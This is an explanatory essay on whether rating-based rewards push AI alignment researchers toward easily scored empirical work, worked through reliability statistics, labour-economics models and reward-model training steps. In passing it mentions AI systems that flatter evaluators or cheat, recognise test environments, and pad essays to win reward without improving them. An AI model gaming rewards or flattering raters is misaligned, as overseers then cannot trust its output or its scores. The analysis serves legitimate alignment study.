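# Rating-based rewards and the bias towards easily scored alignment research

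## The claim and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend and how to check that they do. AI systems now do some of this research themselves. Jan Leike (2025), who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code there. To train such a system to do good research, a developer needs some signal of which research is good, and for parts of alignment the best available signal is the judgement of human experts.

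Experts may score some kinds of research more consistently than others, and training on their scores could then push an AI researcher towards whatever is easy to score. Legibility here means how confidently and consistently a qualified rater can score a piece of research. A legibility bias is a shift of reward towards research that is easier to score, beyond what its merit warrants. The claim that training on ratings produces such a bias is still a hypothesis, and its parts come from different authors.

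Suppose an AI system produces a benchmark study and an essay. The study measures how often five chatbots give way when a user insists on something false. The essay examines what it means for an agent to accept correction, which involves letting people change its goals or switch it off without resisting or only pretending to cooperate. Three experts score both works from 1 to 10. They give the study 6, 7 and 7 and the essay 3, 7 and 10, so both average 6.7. The expert who gave the essay a 3 thinks it confuses two notions of a goal, while the expert who gave it a 10 thinks it clears up an old puzzle, and no experiment would settle which of them is right. Whether the system learns equally from the two averages depends on how the training procedure handles the experts' disagreement.

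### Kinds of alignment research

Empirical alignment research is work on making AI systems safe, and people judge it mainly by experiments and measurements on existing models. The benchmark study is an example. In a real example from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models further on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Readers may disagree about why this happened, but anyone who doubts the result can repeat the training and check it.

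In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, they mostly ask whether a clear number improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In what he calls normal science, they ask looser questions, such as whether the experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. He includes mathematics and logic in normal science because people have strong, settled methods for checking proofs. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods give much help at the time of evaluation. People think about the work, argue, and come to a view, and no later result shows who was right.

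The definition depends on how people can evaluate a work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, which was an enormous conceptual breakthrough but is not conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics. Conceptual alignment research is alignment work that people must judge mainly by argument. One of Carlsmith's examples is the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a model which itself pursues a goal, perhaps a different one from the goal its developers trained it on.

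The boundary between conceptual and empirical work changes over time. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were purely theoretical when people first discussed them. A rater today could compare some claims in a conceptual work from 2019 with experiments that weren't available then.

Prosaic alignment is the view that developers can align advanced AI by extending present machine-learning methods, and the work that follows from that view. Prosaic work is not always empirical, though people sometimes use the two words interchangeably. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other while a human judges who won. The proposal is prosaic because it extends methods that developers already use, but Carlsmith lists the early papers on such techniques as conceptual, because there was little to test them on. A bias towards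 easily scored research would have worked against the debate proposal too, at least in its first years.

Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agents, goals and rational choice are. It is part mathematics and part argument, and the two parts pose very different problems for a rater. For example, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on logical uncertainty is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. A referee can check the theorems line by line, but no proof can establish that the formal criterion captures what good reasoning is, or that it bears on the safety of any machine people will build. Carlsmith counts the paper as conceptual even though he counts mathematics as normal science, which makes sense if the paper matters to alignment mostly because of what its theorems mean.

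Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, draw nearly the same distinction. They call a question conceptual when people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. They treat the Riemann conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, as non-conceptual however hard it is. Their example from voting theory includes both kinds of question. A proof can settle whether a set of axioms for a voting rule contradicts itself, but people have to argue about whether a formal definition is faithful to the intuitive idea behind it. So any claim that agent foundations is hard to rate should apply to its arguments, not its theorems. An AI system that wrote only the theorems might get very consistent scores.

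### From ratings to rewards

A rating-based reward is a training signal for an AI system that comes from people's judgments of its work. Raters can give each piece of work a numerical score, as with the benchmark study and the essay, or pick the better of two pieces.

Expert ratings are slow to collect. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique of a short philosophical text, and a research paper would take far longer. Reinforcement learning, which uses scores to change a system's behaviour, needs many of them. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgements and then scores the system's outputs in their place. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores come close to the raters' scores or, if raters chose between two pieces of work, until the preferred one in each pair tends to get the higher score.

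In a repeated loop, the system then produces several outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. *REM-CTX* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to write peer reviews, uses the same loop with scoring functions of a different kind, adjusting the model to raise the expected score of its candidate reviews. In the basic version of the loop, only one number per output guides the change, so the raters' reasons and doubts affect training only to the extent that they affected that number.

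In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for research ideas from expert ratings. They trained a small language model on 24,445 peer-review records from 2017 to 2024 from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to predict the average of reviewers' overall ratings from a paper's abstract. On 100 submissions from 2025, the model correctly predicted whether a paper's rating was above 5.5 72% of the time, compared with 65% for human researchers with reviewing experience. With a sample this small, the gap could easily be chance. They attached the reward model to an AI agent that searches for better solutions to mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a space. The agent drops ideas that score too low before writing any code for them.

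AlphaResearch is only a partial example, because Yu and colleagues used the reward model as a filter and did not train the agent on its scores, and the agent's problems were unrelated to alignment. But their data show how easily raters' doubt can be lost. Because they trained the reward model on the average rating, a paper with scores of 6, 7 and 7 would have looked the same in the data as one with scores of 3, 7 and 10. *ProReviewer* (2026), another paper on AI-written reviews, reports that ICLR reviewers also state how confident they are in their ratings. The AlphaResearch reward model learned only from abstracts and average ratings, so its training data left out this confidence too.

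### Reliability, and crisp and fuzzy tasks

Talk of research that is "hard to rate" needs a measure. Statisticians treat a rating as the sum of two parts, the quality of the work and an error that differs from rater to rater. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

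Reliability runs from 0, where ratings are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no error. Suppose we rate benchmark studies and essays on the ten-point scale, and true quality within each group has a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. If raters of benchmark studies typically err by 1 point, the reliability of their ratings is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If raters of essays typically err by 3 points, the reliability of their ratings is 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or about 0.31.

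Reliability is a property of a whole set of works and raters, so we cannot estimate it from the scores of a single essay. It also depends on how much the works differ in quality. If nearly all benchmark studies were about equally good, with a standard deviation of half a point, the same careful raters would reach a reliability of only 0.2. Ratings of routine experiments could therefore, in principle, be less reliable than ratings of essays that range from brilliant to worthless.

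The other feature is that agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. In practice, statisticians estimate reliability from how well raters agree, so the estimate can't distinguish a mistake that all raters share from real quality. For example, a panel whose members all overrate long papers would seem highly reliable.

Agreement also varies with the question raters answer. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, four experts scored a critique of approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores for how successfully the critique attacked its target ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. A developer who collects ratings can therefore get more or less agreement about the same work by changing the question.

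Alignment researchers more often describe the difficulty in terms of tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which are two ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well.

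Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Systematic flaws differ from low reliability, since raters who all make the same error will agree with one another. Much of their argument concerns these shared errors and would hold even if every panel of experts were unanimous.

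They also find fuzzy tasks throughout empirical work. An AI system that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read the transcripts and how to present them. The benchmark study in the opening case contains such choices, and its three experts may not have examined them. So empirical research is at best easier to rate than conceptual research by a margin that has not yet been measured.

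### The claim in four premises

With these terms in place, the claim has four premises:

1. Qualified raters score empirical alignment research more reliably than conceptual alignment research, including the conceptual part of agent foundations.
2. The process that turns ratings into rewards gives less reliably rated work a lower reward, or makes the system learn less from it.
3. The system in training can choose between kinds of work, or can drift from one kind to another.
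4. Ease of rating does not track merit closely enough to justify the shift.

The conclusion is that training on ratings pushes AI researchers towards empirical work further than the merit of that work warrants.

The premise about rewards covers two mechanisms. If unreliable ratings lead to lower rewards, the system learns to avoid essays. But if they only weaken learning, the system may write essays as often as before but improve only at benchmark studies. In the opening case, the scores alone don't imply either outcome. Both works average 6.7, so a procedure that uses the plain average as the reward treats them equally, and something else in the process would have to put the essay at a disadvantage.

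Assigning the essay doesn't avoid the premise about choice, because a system can still drift within a fixed assignment. If a developer asks it what it means for an agent to accept correction, it might devote two pages to that question and ten to an experiment on how chatbots respond to a shutdown command, because raters can agree on the experiment.

Two related claims predict a similar tilt for other reasons. One is that raters favour their own school. If most of the available experts are experimentalists, they may mark down theory because they think little of it. This would be a bias in what raters value, and it could exist even if they agreed almost perfectly. A developer could reduce it by hiring a different panel, but that would not remove a legibility bias. Even a panel made up entirely of agent-foundations researchers would produce a legibility bias if its members disagreed more about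 essays than about experiments and the training process penalised disagreement.

The other neighbouring claim is that tasks with automatic checks get more training. An outcome-gradable problem is a research problem on which an agreed metric can score progress automatically, without a human rater. Leike calls automated alignment research as a whole "a hard fuzzy task" and reports little progress on such tasks at Anthropic, but he also lists areas where researchers have made progress measurable. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Its metric, performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance that training closes. If developers train mostly on problems like these, AI researchers will become good at them whatever human raters do. The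 two claims differ on mathematics. Automatic checking, including proof-checking, would favour the theorems of agent foundations as much as experiments, and it would not help an empirical study whose value only an expert can judge.

The word "legible" has another use in the field. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, and he argues that researchers should prioritize the problems those leaders cannot see. His term describes problems and the people who decide about deploying AI, whereas here it describes finished research and the experts who score it. Work can be legible in one sense but not the other. For example, a specialist may find a theorem about rational agents easy to check, while a minister may not understand it at all.

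The premises are not equally well supported. Carlsmith makes the fullest case that empirical work is easier to evaluate. He points to the long record of consensus and progress in the empirical sciences and the persistent disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics, and adds that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. He concedes that analytic philosophers often agree on which work is of top quality even when they disagree about the answers, but he thinks the remaining disagreement is still a reason for pessimism. Cooper and colleagues base their dataset on a more hopeful thesis, that people disagree much less when they evaluate an argument in its context than when they evaluate a conclusion. If raters scored the essay on the quality of its arguments, regardless of whether they agreed with its conclusion, the scores of 3 and 10 might move closer together.

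Bowkis and colleagues are the closest source on whether the system can choose its work. They describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and directions, and a later one in which AI agents propose directions and people evaluate the results, much as a funding body does. The premise that the system can choose its work is weak at the early stage but plausible at the later one. They also count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, which suggests that a drift towards easily rated work could go unnoticed, though they do not argue that such a drift will happen.

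The premise about merit is the most disputed. Carlsmith reports that some people in the field think conceptual work is nearly the only kind that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. He also argues for automating empirical research first, and if he is right, some bias towards empirical work would be welcome.

The remaining step is from unreliable ratings to lower reward or weaker learning, and existing arguments help least with this one. Carlsmith says evaluation matters for training because developers can train directly on the evaluators' verdicts. But the failures he fears when evaluation is poor are systems that flatter their evaluators, systems that cheat, and evaluators who have no idea what to make of the output. These failures would produce a lot of bad conceptual research, and they give no reason to expect less conceptual research overall. To expect less, we would need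 to show that noise in the ratings itself lowers the essay's reward or weakens learning from it.

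## Statistical theory: choosing between works rated with unequal noise

Noise in the ratings can raise or lower the essay's reward, depending on what the developer does with the scores. A small model shows this.

Suppose an AI system produces many empirical and many conceptual works. True quality follows the same normal distribution in both kinds, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a work of quality 1 is better than about 84% of its kind. Raters' errors are random and average zero. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 for empirical work and 0.3 for conceptual work. The error variance is then 0.67 for empirical ratings and 2.33 for conceptual ones.

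Because the errors average zero, the average rating of each kind is also zero, and a developer who used every rating directly as the reward would favour neither. A preference for one kind can arise only when the developer treats some scores differently from others, for example by keeping the high ones. The two kinds have equal merit by construction, so any such preference in this model is a legibility bias.

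### Selecting on raw scores

Suppose the developer keeps every work that scores above 2 and trains the system to produce more like it. About 6% of the empirical works and about 14% of the conceptual works pass. Conceptual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.83, compared with 1.29 for empirical ratings, so a larger share of them exceeds any high threshold.

Most of the extra passes are due to luck. A work with a true quality of exactly 2 passes half the time, whether it is empirical or conceptual. A work of average quality passes 0.7% of the time if it is empirical and 9.5% of the time if it is conceptual, so the conceptual works that pass have an average true quality of about 0.88, while the empirical ones average 1.53. This developer's training data would lean towards conceptual work, and much of that work would be mediocre.

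Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, prove a general version of this result. They study a decision-maker, such as an employer or a university, who selects a fixed share of candidates from a pool made up of two groups. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups. The decision-maker's estimates of quality are unbiased but noisier for one group, by an amount the decision-maker does not know. If the pool is very large and there are places for fewer than half of the candidates, choosing the highest estimates regardless of group selects a larger share of the noisier group than of the other.

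When there are places for more than half of the candidates, the result reverses, because noise also pushes some decent candidates far down the list. In the research example, a lenient developer who discarded only the works that scored below −1 would keep 78% of the empirical works and 71% of the conceptual ones. So even with raw scores, the kind of work favoured depends on how strict the developer is.

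### Selecting on shrunken scores

A developer who knows that conceptual ratings are noisier can take this into account through shrinkage, which means pulling an uncertain score towards the average, and pulling harder the noisier the score. When quality and errors are both normal, the best estimate of a work's quality is

estimated quality = (1 − reliability) × average for its kind + reliability × rating

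Here both averages are 0, so the estimate is the reliability times the rating. A rating of 3 becomes 1.8 for an experiment and 0.9 for an essay. The essay's rating is reduced more because a high rating for an essay is more likely to be luck.

Suppose the developer now keeps every work with a shrunken score above 1. An empirical work then needs a rating above 1.67, and a conceptual work needs one above 3.33. About 10% of the empirical works pass, compared with about 3% of the conceptual works, so the selection now favours empirical work.

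| Selection rule | Empirical works that pass | Their average true quality | Conceptual works that pass | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score above 2 | 6% | 1.53 | 14% | 0.88 |
| Shrunken score above 1 | 10% | 1.37 | 3% | 1.22 |

Shrinkage excludes some excellent essays. An essay of true quality 2, better than about 98% of essays, has a 19% chance of passing the second rule, while an experiment of the same quality has a 66% chance.

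Even so, a developer who only wants the best set of finished works should use shrunken scores. Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting on shrunken scores gives the highest expected quality, and that it under-selects the noisier group when there are places for fewer than half of the works. With equal numbers of empirical and conceptual works and places for about a tenth of them, raw scores select 6% of the empirical works and 14% of the conceptual ones, with an average true quality of 1.08. Shrunken scores select 14% of the empirical works and 6% of the conceptual ones, which raises the average to 1.19. Taking the best-scoring tenth of each kind would give an average of 1.16. A developer can use such equal quotas without knowing how noisy the scores are, and Emelianov and colleagues prove that they give higher expected quality than raw scores unless there are places for exactly half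 of the works.

The result about quotas depends somewhat on how quality is distributed. In simulations where a few candidates held much of the total quality, quotas did between 0.1% worse and 40% better than raw scores. The same researchers also treated the scores of 384,977 candidates in a 2009 Indian entrance exam as true quality and added their own noise, usually more for women than for men. Quotas improved the selection by up to about 30% when the noise was very unequal, but made it about 2% worse when the noise was similar, because more men had very high scores. Since the noise was artificial, this experiment cannot show how noisy real examiners are.

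### The economics of statistical discrimination

These models draw on an idea from labour economics. In *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, Phelps (1972) asked how an employer with no dislike of any group might still treat applicants with equal scores differently. The employer gives each applicant a test that measures qualification with some error. An employer who cannot see the applicants has to interpret all scores in the same way. Phelps gives the example of the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned musicians behind an opaque screen. An employer who can see an applicant's race or sex combines the test score with beliefs about the group, and relies more on those beliefs when the test is less informative.

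The two main cases in Phelps's paper are a group that the employer believes to be less qualified on average and a group whose true qualifications vary more. He considers unequal noise only in a short closing passage, where the test measures white applicants more accurately than black applicants. The employer's prediction then rises more steeply with the score for white applicants, which helps them at high scores and hurts them at low ones.

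His case of unequal spread matters for research too, because the model above assumes that good and bad essays are no further apart than good and bad experiments. If conceptual quality varied more, a high score for an essay would be more credible. With the same noise as before, the tilt under shrunken scores disappears once the standard deviation of conceptual quality reaches about 1.23, compared with 1 for empirical work. If it reached 2, about 26% of conceptual works and 10% of empirical works would pass the bar of 1. Anyone who believes that conceptual research contains a few brilliant works and many worthless ones therefore has less reason to worry about shrinkage.

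Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that Phelps's model does not explain why one group would earn less overall. If two groups are equally able on average and employers pay each worker's estimated ability, both groups earn the same on average. High scorers in the group with noisier scores earn less than equally high scorers in the other group, but low scorers earn more, and the differences cancel. Likewise, shrinkage alone brings the rewards for essays closer together without lowering their average.

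Aigner and Cain then describe two ways noise could lower a group's average pay. One is a hiring cut-off, which they base on work by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. If employers hire only people whose estimated ability exceeds some level, the low scorers who would have gained from shrinkage get nothing. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, so employers hire half of the first group and nobody from the second. Selecting shrunken scores above 1 has a milder form of the same effect.

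The effect grows as places become scarcer. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which the probability that the better-measured group takes every place approaches 1 as the number of candidates per place increases. In the research example, raising the bar for shrunken scores from 1 to 2 increases the number of empirical works that pass for each conceptual one from about 3 to about 38. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring outputs for training would keep almost no essays.

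Risk aversion is the other way that noisier ratings can put essays at a disadvantage. After seeing a rating, an employer or developer is still unsure of the work's true quality, with a remaining variance of 0.4 for an experiment and 0.7 for an essay. If a developer subtracts half of this variance from each estimate as a penalty for uncertainty, experiments lose 0.2 points and essays lose 0.35. Essays therefore receive 0.15 points less on average, although they are equally good. Unlike shrinkage, this penalty lowers the estimates for good and bad essays alike.

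Aigner and Cain doubted that either effect explains much discrimination in labour markets. They judged the pay gaps of their time, perhaps 10 to 30%, too large to be explained by employers' aversion to risk. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, less cautious employers would bid up the pay of undervalued workers, and a large penalty would encourage someone to develop a better test. Some of these reasons apply less well to training an AI system, because a single developer sets the rewards and no competitor can reward undervalued essays more highly. But the developer can easily average over many works, so a heavy penalty for risk is hard to justify in training too.

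### What an author gains by changing the kind of work

So far the works already exist and the developer chooses among them. The claim about AI researchers also concerns what they will produce next, and for this we need to know what an author of given ability can expect from each kind. Aigner and Cain's equations give the answer. A work's expected shrunken score is its reliability times its true quality, when the average is 0:

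| True quality of the work | Expected shrunken score as empirical work | Expected shrunken score as conceptual work |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| −1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Authors whose work is better than average therefore gain by moving to the kind that raters can score reliably, where ratings reflect more of its quality, while those whose work is worse than average gain by moving to the noisier kind. An author who can write an experimental paper of quality 1 needs an essay of quality 2 to expect the same reward, which means reaching the top 2% of essays rather than the top 16% of experiments.

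If the reward is the raw score, work of quality 1 has an expected reward of 1 as either an experiment or an essay, so the author has no reason to switch between them. If only scores above 2 are rewarded, the incentive instead favours essays. Work of quality 1 then passes 11% of the time as an experiment and 26% of the time as an essay, because essay scores are noisier, so an author who is good but not outstanding does better to write an essay.

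Whether an AI system counts as a good author depends on the average towards which the developer shrinks its scores. If the developer set that average from an earlier and weaker model's work, most of the new system's output might lie above it, and shrinkage would push the system towards experiments. This effect would grow as the system improved, until the developer updated the average. Shrinkage would have no such effect on a system that did only average work.

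Labour economists mostly study workers who cannot change group, but they have also studied how noise affects effort. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro summarise, workers pay for training before they enter the labour market, and employers then pay them their estimated productivity. Workers invest in proportion to the reliability of the employers' signal, since their wages will reflect only that fraction of any improvement. With the reliabilities used here, an author would put half as much effort into an essay as into an experiment. This could happen even if a developer fixed the number of essays in advance. The essays would then get worse and no longer deserve the same rewards as experiments.

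*Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who choose how much effort to make and compete for a limited number of equally valuable places. Effort raises expected quality, but each additional unit is harder than the last. The decision-maker knows each candidate's effort and selects on shrunken scores. When places are very valuable and effort is equally hard for everyone, the noisier group works harder on average and wins places at a higher rate, the opposite of what happens when candidates' quality is fixed.

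This happens because a decision-maker with a poor test relies more on other information, in this case effort. Extra effort is therefore more likely to win a place for candidates in the noisier group. The assumption that effort is visible helps explain the result, though the 2022 paper reports that its results extend to hidden effort. In research, visible effort might be the length of an essay or the number of objections it answers, and an AI system could increase either without improving the argument.

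The same paper also finds that, when the places are valuable enough, a group that finds effort harder loses out whichever group is noisier. An AI system that found it easier to do good experiments than to write good essays might drift towards experiments for that reason alone, and an observer could easily mistake this for a legibility bias. When places are scarce and worth little, the noisier group loses out, as it does when quality is fixed. The paper also reports that its results swap the two groups if the decision-maker uses raw scores. Which group is favoured therefore depends on how valuable the reward is and how hard the work is for each group, as well as on how the scores are treated.

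### Errors that raters share

All the results above assume that raters' errors average zero, so with enough independent raters the errors would cancel out in the average score. Hiring more raters does not remove an error that all raters share, which can make scores too high or too low.

In the simplest case, raters make the same error on every work of one kind. If every rater marks conceptual works down by 1 point, the share of them with a raw score above 2 falls from 14% to 5%, slightly below the 6% for empirical works. If every rater instead marks conceptual works up by 1 point, and the developer still shrinks all scores towards 0, the share of them that pass the bar of 1 rises from 3% to 10%, about the same as for empirical works. In both cases, a shared error of one standard deviation of true quality cancels the effect of the noise.

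Shrinkage doesn't remove this sort of error. Suppose raters overrate essays by 1 point and the developer shrinks each score towards the average rating for its own kind of work, a natural choice for someone who doesn't want to assume that the kinds are equal. The average rating for essays is now 1, so the full error remains and half of all essays pass the bar of 1.

Aigner and Cain considered constant errors unimportant because someone who knows the size of an error can correct for it. An employer can learn its size by watching how workers perform after they are hired, and competitors will drive out employers who persistently misjudge a group, unless all employers make the same mistake. But conceptual research is by definition work that no later result settles, so its raters have no equivalent of job performance to learn from. A developer could subtract each kind's average rating from its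 scores, but this would remove any real difference in merit between the kinds along with the error. The developer could not tell from the ratings alone which of the two had been removed.

Emelianov and colleagues describe how their 2020 model could include a constant error against one group, but leave the analysis to future work. They suggest that such bias may be easier to fix than unequal noise when a developer has data on the true outcomes, but conceptual research lacks such data.

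Shared errors can also vary from one work to another. For example, all raters might overrate fluent essays and underrate essays that are awkward but correct. Suppose such errors account for 1 point of the 2.33 points of error variance in conceptual ratings, and the rest is independent noise. Raters then agree as much as they would if reliability were 0.6, although it is still 0.3. A developer who estimates reliability from agreement will shrink essay scores no more than experiment scores. About 18% of essays then have a shrunken score above 1, and the developer expects their average quality to be 1.59, but it is actually 0.80. With enough raters, the independent noise would average out and the estimated reliability would approach 1, but the true reliability could never rise above 0.5.

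Shared errors can also affect empirical work. If every rater accepts a test environment that the AI system under study can recognise as a test, they may all overrate the experiment by the same amount. A developer who used shrunken scores would then trust those ratings more because the raters agreed.

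## How reward training treats raters' doubt

Ordinary steps in reward training can have effects similar to shrinking scores or applying a cut-off, even when the developer doesn't intend them. A step may penalise raters' doubt, ignore it or even reward it, depending on details that have little to do with research.

### Discarding disputed ratings

Developers often clean their ratings before they train a reward model. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the chip company Nvidia did this for a dataset with two chatbot answers to each prompt. At least three people rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answers. The researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together, and if even these differed by more than 2 points for either answer, they dropped both answers.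 This last step removed about 10% of the data.

The researchers removed conflicting ratings because noisy ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score, although they recognised that some disagreement reflects personal preference and not error. Agreement about helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this rise came from clearer guidelines, and part from removing the conflicting ratings.

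A limit of 2 points on a five-point scale is half the scale's width, equivalent to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale of the opening case. The benchmark study's scores of 6, 7 and 7 fall within that limit. The essay's scores of 3, 7 and 10 do not, so it goes to two more raters. If they give it 9 and 10, the developer keeps 9, 10 and 10, and the essay's average rises from 6.7 to 9.7. If they give it 2 and 4, the developer keeps 2, 3 and 4, and the average falls to 3. In both cases, the raters appear to agree in the final data because the developer has dropped the scores that differed most.

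How many essays the filter removes depends on these extra raters. Suppose, as before, that raters typically err by 1 point on studies and 3 points on essays. If a developer used only three raters and dropped every work on which they differed by more than 4.5 points, it would lose about 54% of essays but less than 1% of studies. Adding two raters and using the three closest scores would cut the loss to 2 or 3% of essays. The full procedure therefore mostly hides raters' doubt about essays rather than removing the essays.

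The effect of removal depends on how the developer uses the data. If the system learns by imitating the remaining works, the simple filter turns an equal mix into about 68% studies and 32% essays, which is a direct penalty for doubt. If the data only train a reward model, nothing lowers the essays' rewards, but the model has fewer essays to learn from, and its errors about them could go in either direction.

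In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons in which raters said which of two answers was better, and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3. They again kept the three closest ratings for each comparison and dropped the comparison if these differed by more than 2 points, because the task might be "overly subjective" or the raters might have missed something important. They also rounded the average preference to a whole number and left ties out of reward-model training. Votes of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so a comparison with a narrow majority can be left out as a tie. Narrow majorities would presumably be more common for essays. But neither dataset contains alignment research, and a developer who valued conceptual work might choose a different rule.

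### Learning from pairwise choices

Many developers ask raters to choose between two outputs and then fit the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If raters prefer A to B with probability p, the reward gap between A and B that best fits their choices is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose raters pick a good empirical paper over a bad one 80% of the time, but a good conceptual paper over a bad one only 60% of the time. The gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39, for the empirical papers and ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for the conceptual ones.

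Collecting more comparisons makes the estimates of 80% and 60% more precise but doesn't close this difference. Training on the majority vote of several raters per pair doesn't close it either. With three independent raters, the majority is right 90% of the time for empirical papers and 65% for conceptual ones, which increases the gaps to 2.15 and 0.61.

Noisy raters and papers of similar quality both bring choices nearer to 50%, and the Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish the two cases. It therefore has a form of shrinkage built in.

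Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict numerical ratings, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If raters' errors average zero, such a model would learn the full difference between good and bad essays once it had enough data. With little data, it would tend to predict something near the average for essays it can't tell apart. More data would therefore remove the distortion caused by raters' doubt, which is permanent in a model trained on pairwise choices.

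Real reward models may not follow the Bradley-Terry arithmetic closely. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two sets of comparisons between chatbot answers, including HelpSteer2 with the disputed ratings put back. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other. The reward models gave these pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed. When the researchers used gap size to identify the divided pairs, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority view did not help.

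So a reward model might score essays almost as far apart as experiments, and often in the wrong order. This would weaken the legibility bias at this step but might not remove it. The model can easily identify a text as an essay, so it could learn to give essays smaller score gaps on average, even if it cannot predict which essays experts will disagree about. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and most of the disagreements they examined involved things like length, format and unclear requests. Disagreement over whether an argument works may be easier or harder to predict from the text.

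### The penalty for leaving the starting model

When developers train a system on a reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to the model they started from. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the standard form:

training reward = reward − β × ln(new probability of the output ÷ its starting probability)

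A higher β keeps the system closer to its starting point. If training reached the best possible result under this rule, each output's new probability would be proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward ÷ β).

To see how this affects the mix of work, suppose the starting model writes equal numbers of empirical and conceptual papers, half of each kind are good, and each kind has an average reward of 0. Given the Bradley-Terry gaps, good empirical papers then get a reward of 0.69 and bad ones −0.69, while good conceptual papers get 0.20 and bad ones −0.20.

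With β = 0.5, a good empirical paper has a weight of exp(0.69 ÷ 0.5), or 4, and a bad one has 0.25, so empirical papers average 2.13. Good and bad conceptual papers have weights of 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08. The empirical share is 2.13 ÷ (2.13 + 1.08), or about 66%.

| β | Weights of good and bad empirical papers | Weights of good and bad conceptual papers | Final mix, empirical to conceptual |
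|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 1.22 and 0.82 | 55:45 |
| 0.5 | 4 and 0.25 | 1.5 and 0.67 | 66:34 |
| 0.25 | 16 and 0.06 | 2.25 and 0.44 | 86:14 |

The mix shifts even though the two kinds have the same average reward. The exponential increases the weight of a reward above the average more than it reduces the weight of one equally far below, so it favours whichever kind has the wider spread of rewards. Pairwise training narrows the spread for essays. Reward training would most clearly reward doubt if the reward were a raw rating with all its noise, because essays would then have the wider spread and the same formula would favour them.

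The 80% and 60% figures are illustrative and make the contrast rather strong. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, 0.6 and 0.3, raters comparing two works one point apart would pick the better one 81% of the time for empirical work and 68% for conceptual work. The mix of empirical to conceptual work would then be about 63:37 at β = 0.5 and 79:21 at β = 0.25. Real training also stops well before the optimum, which would make the shift smaller.

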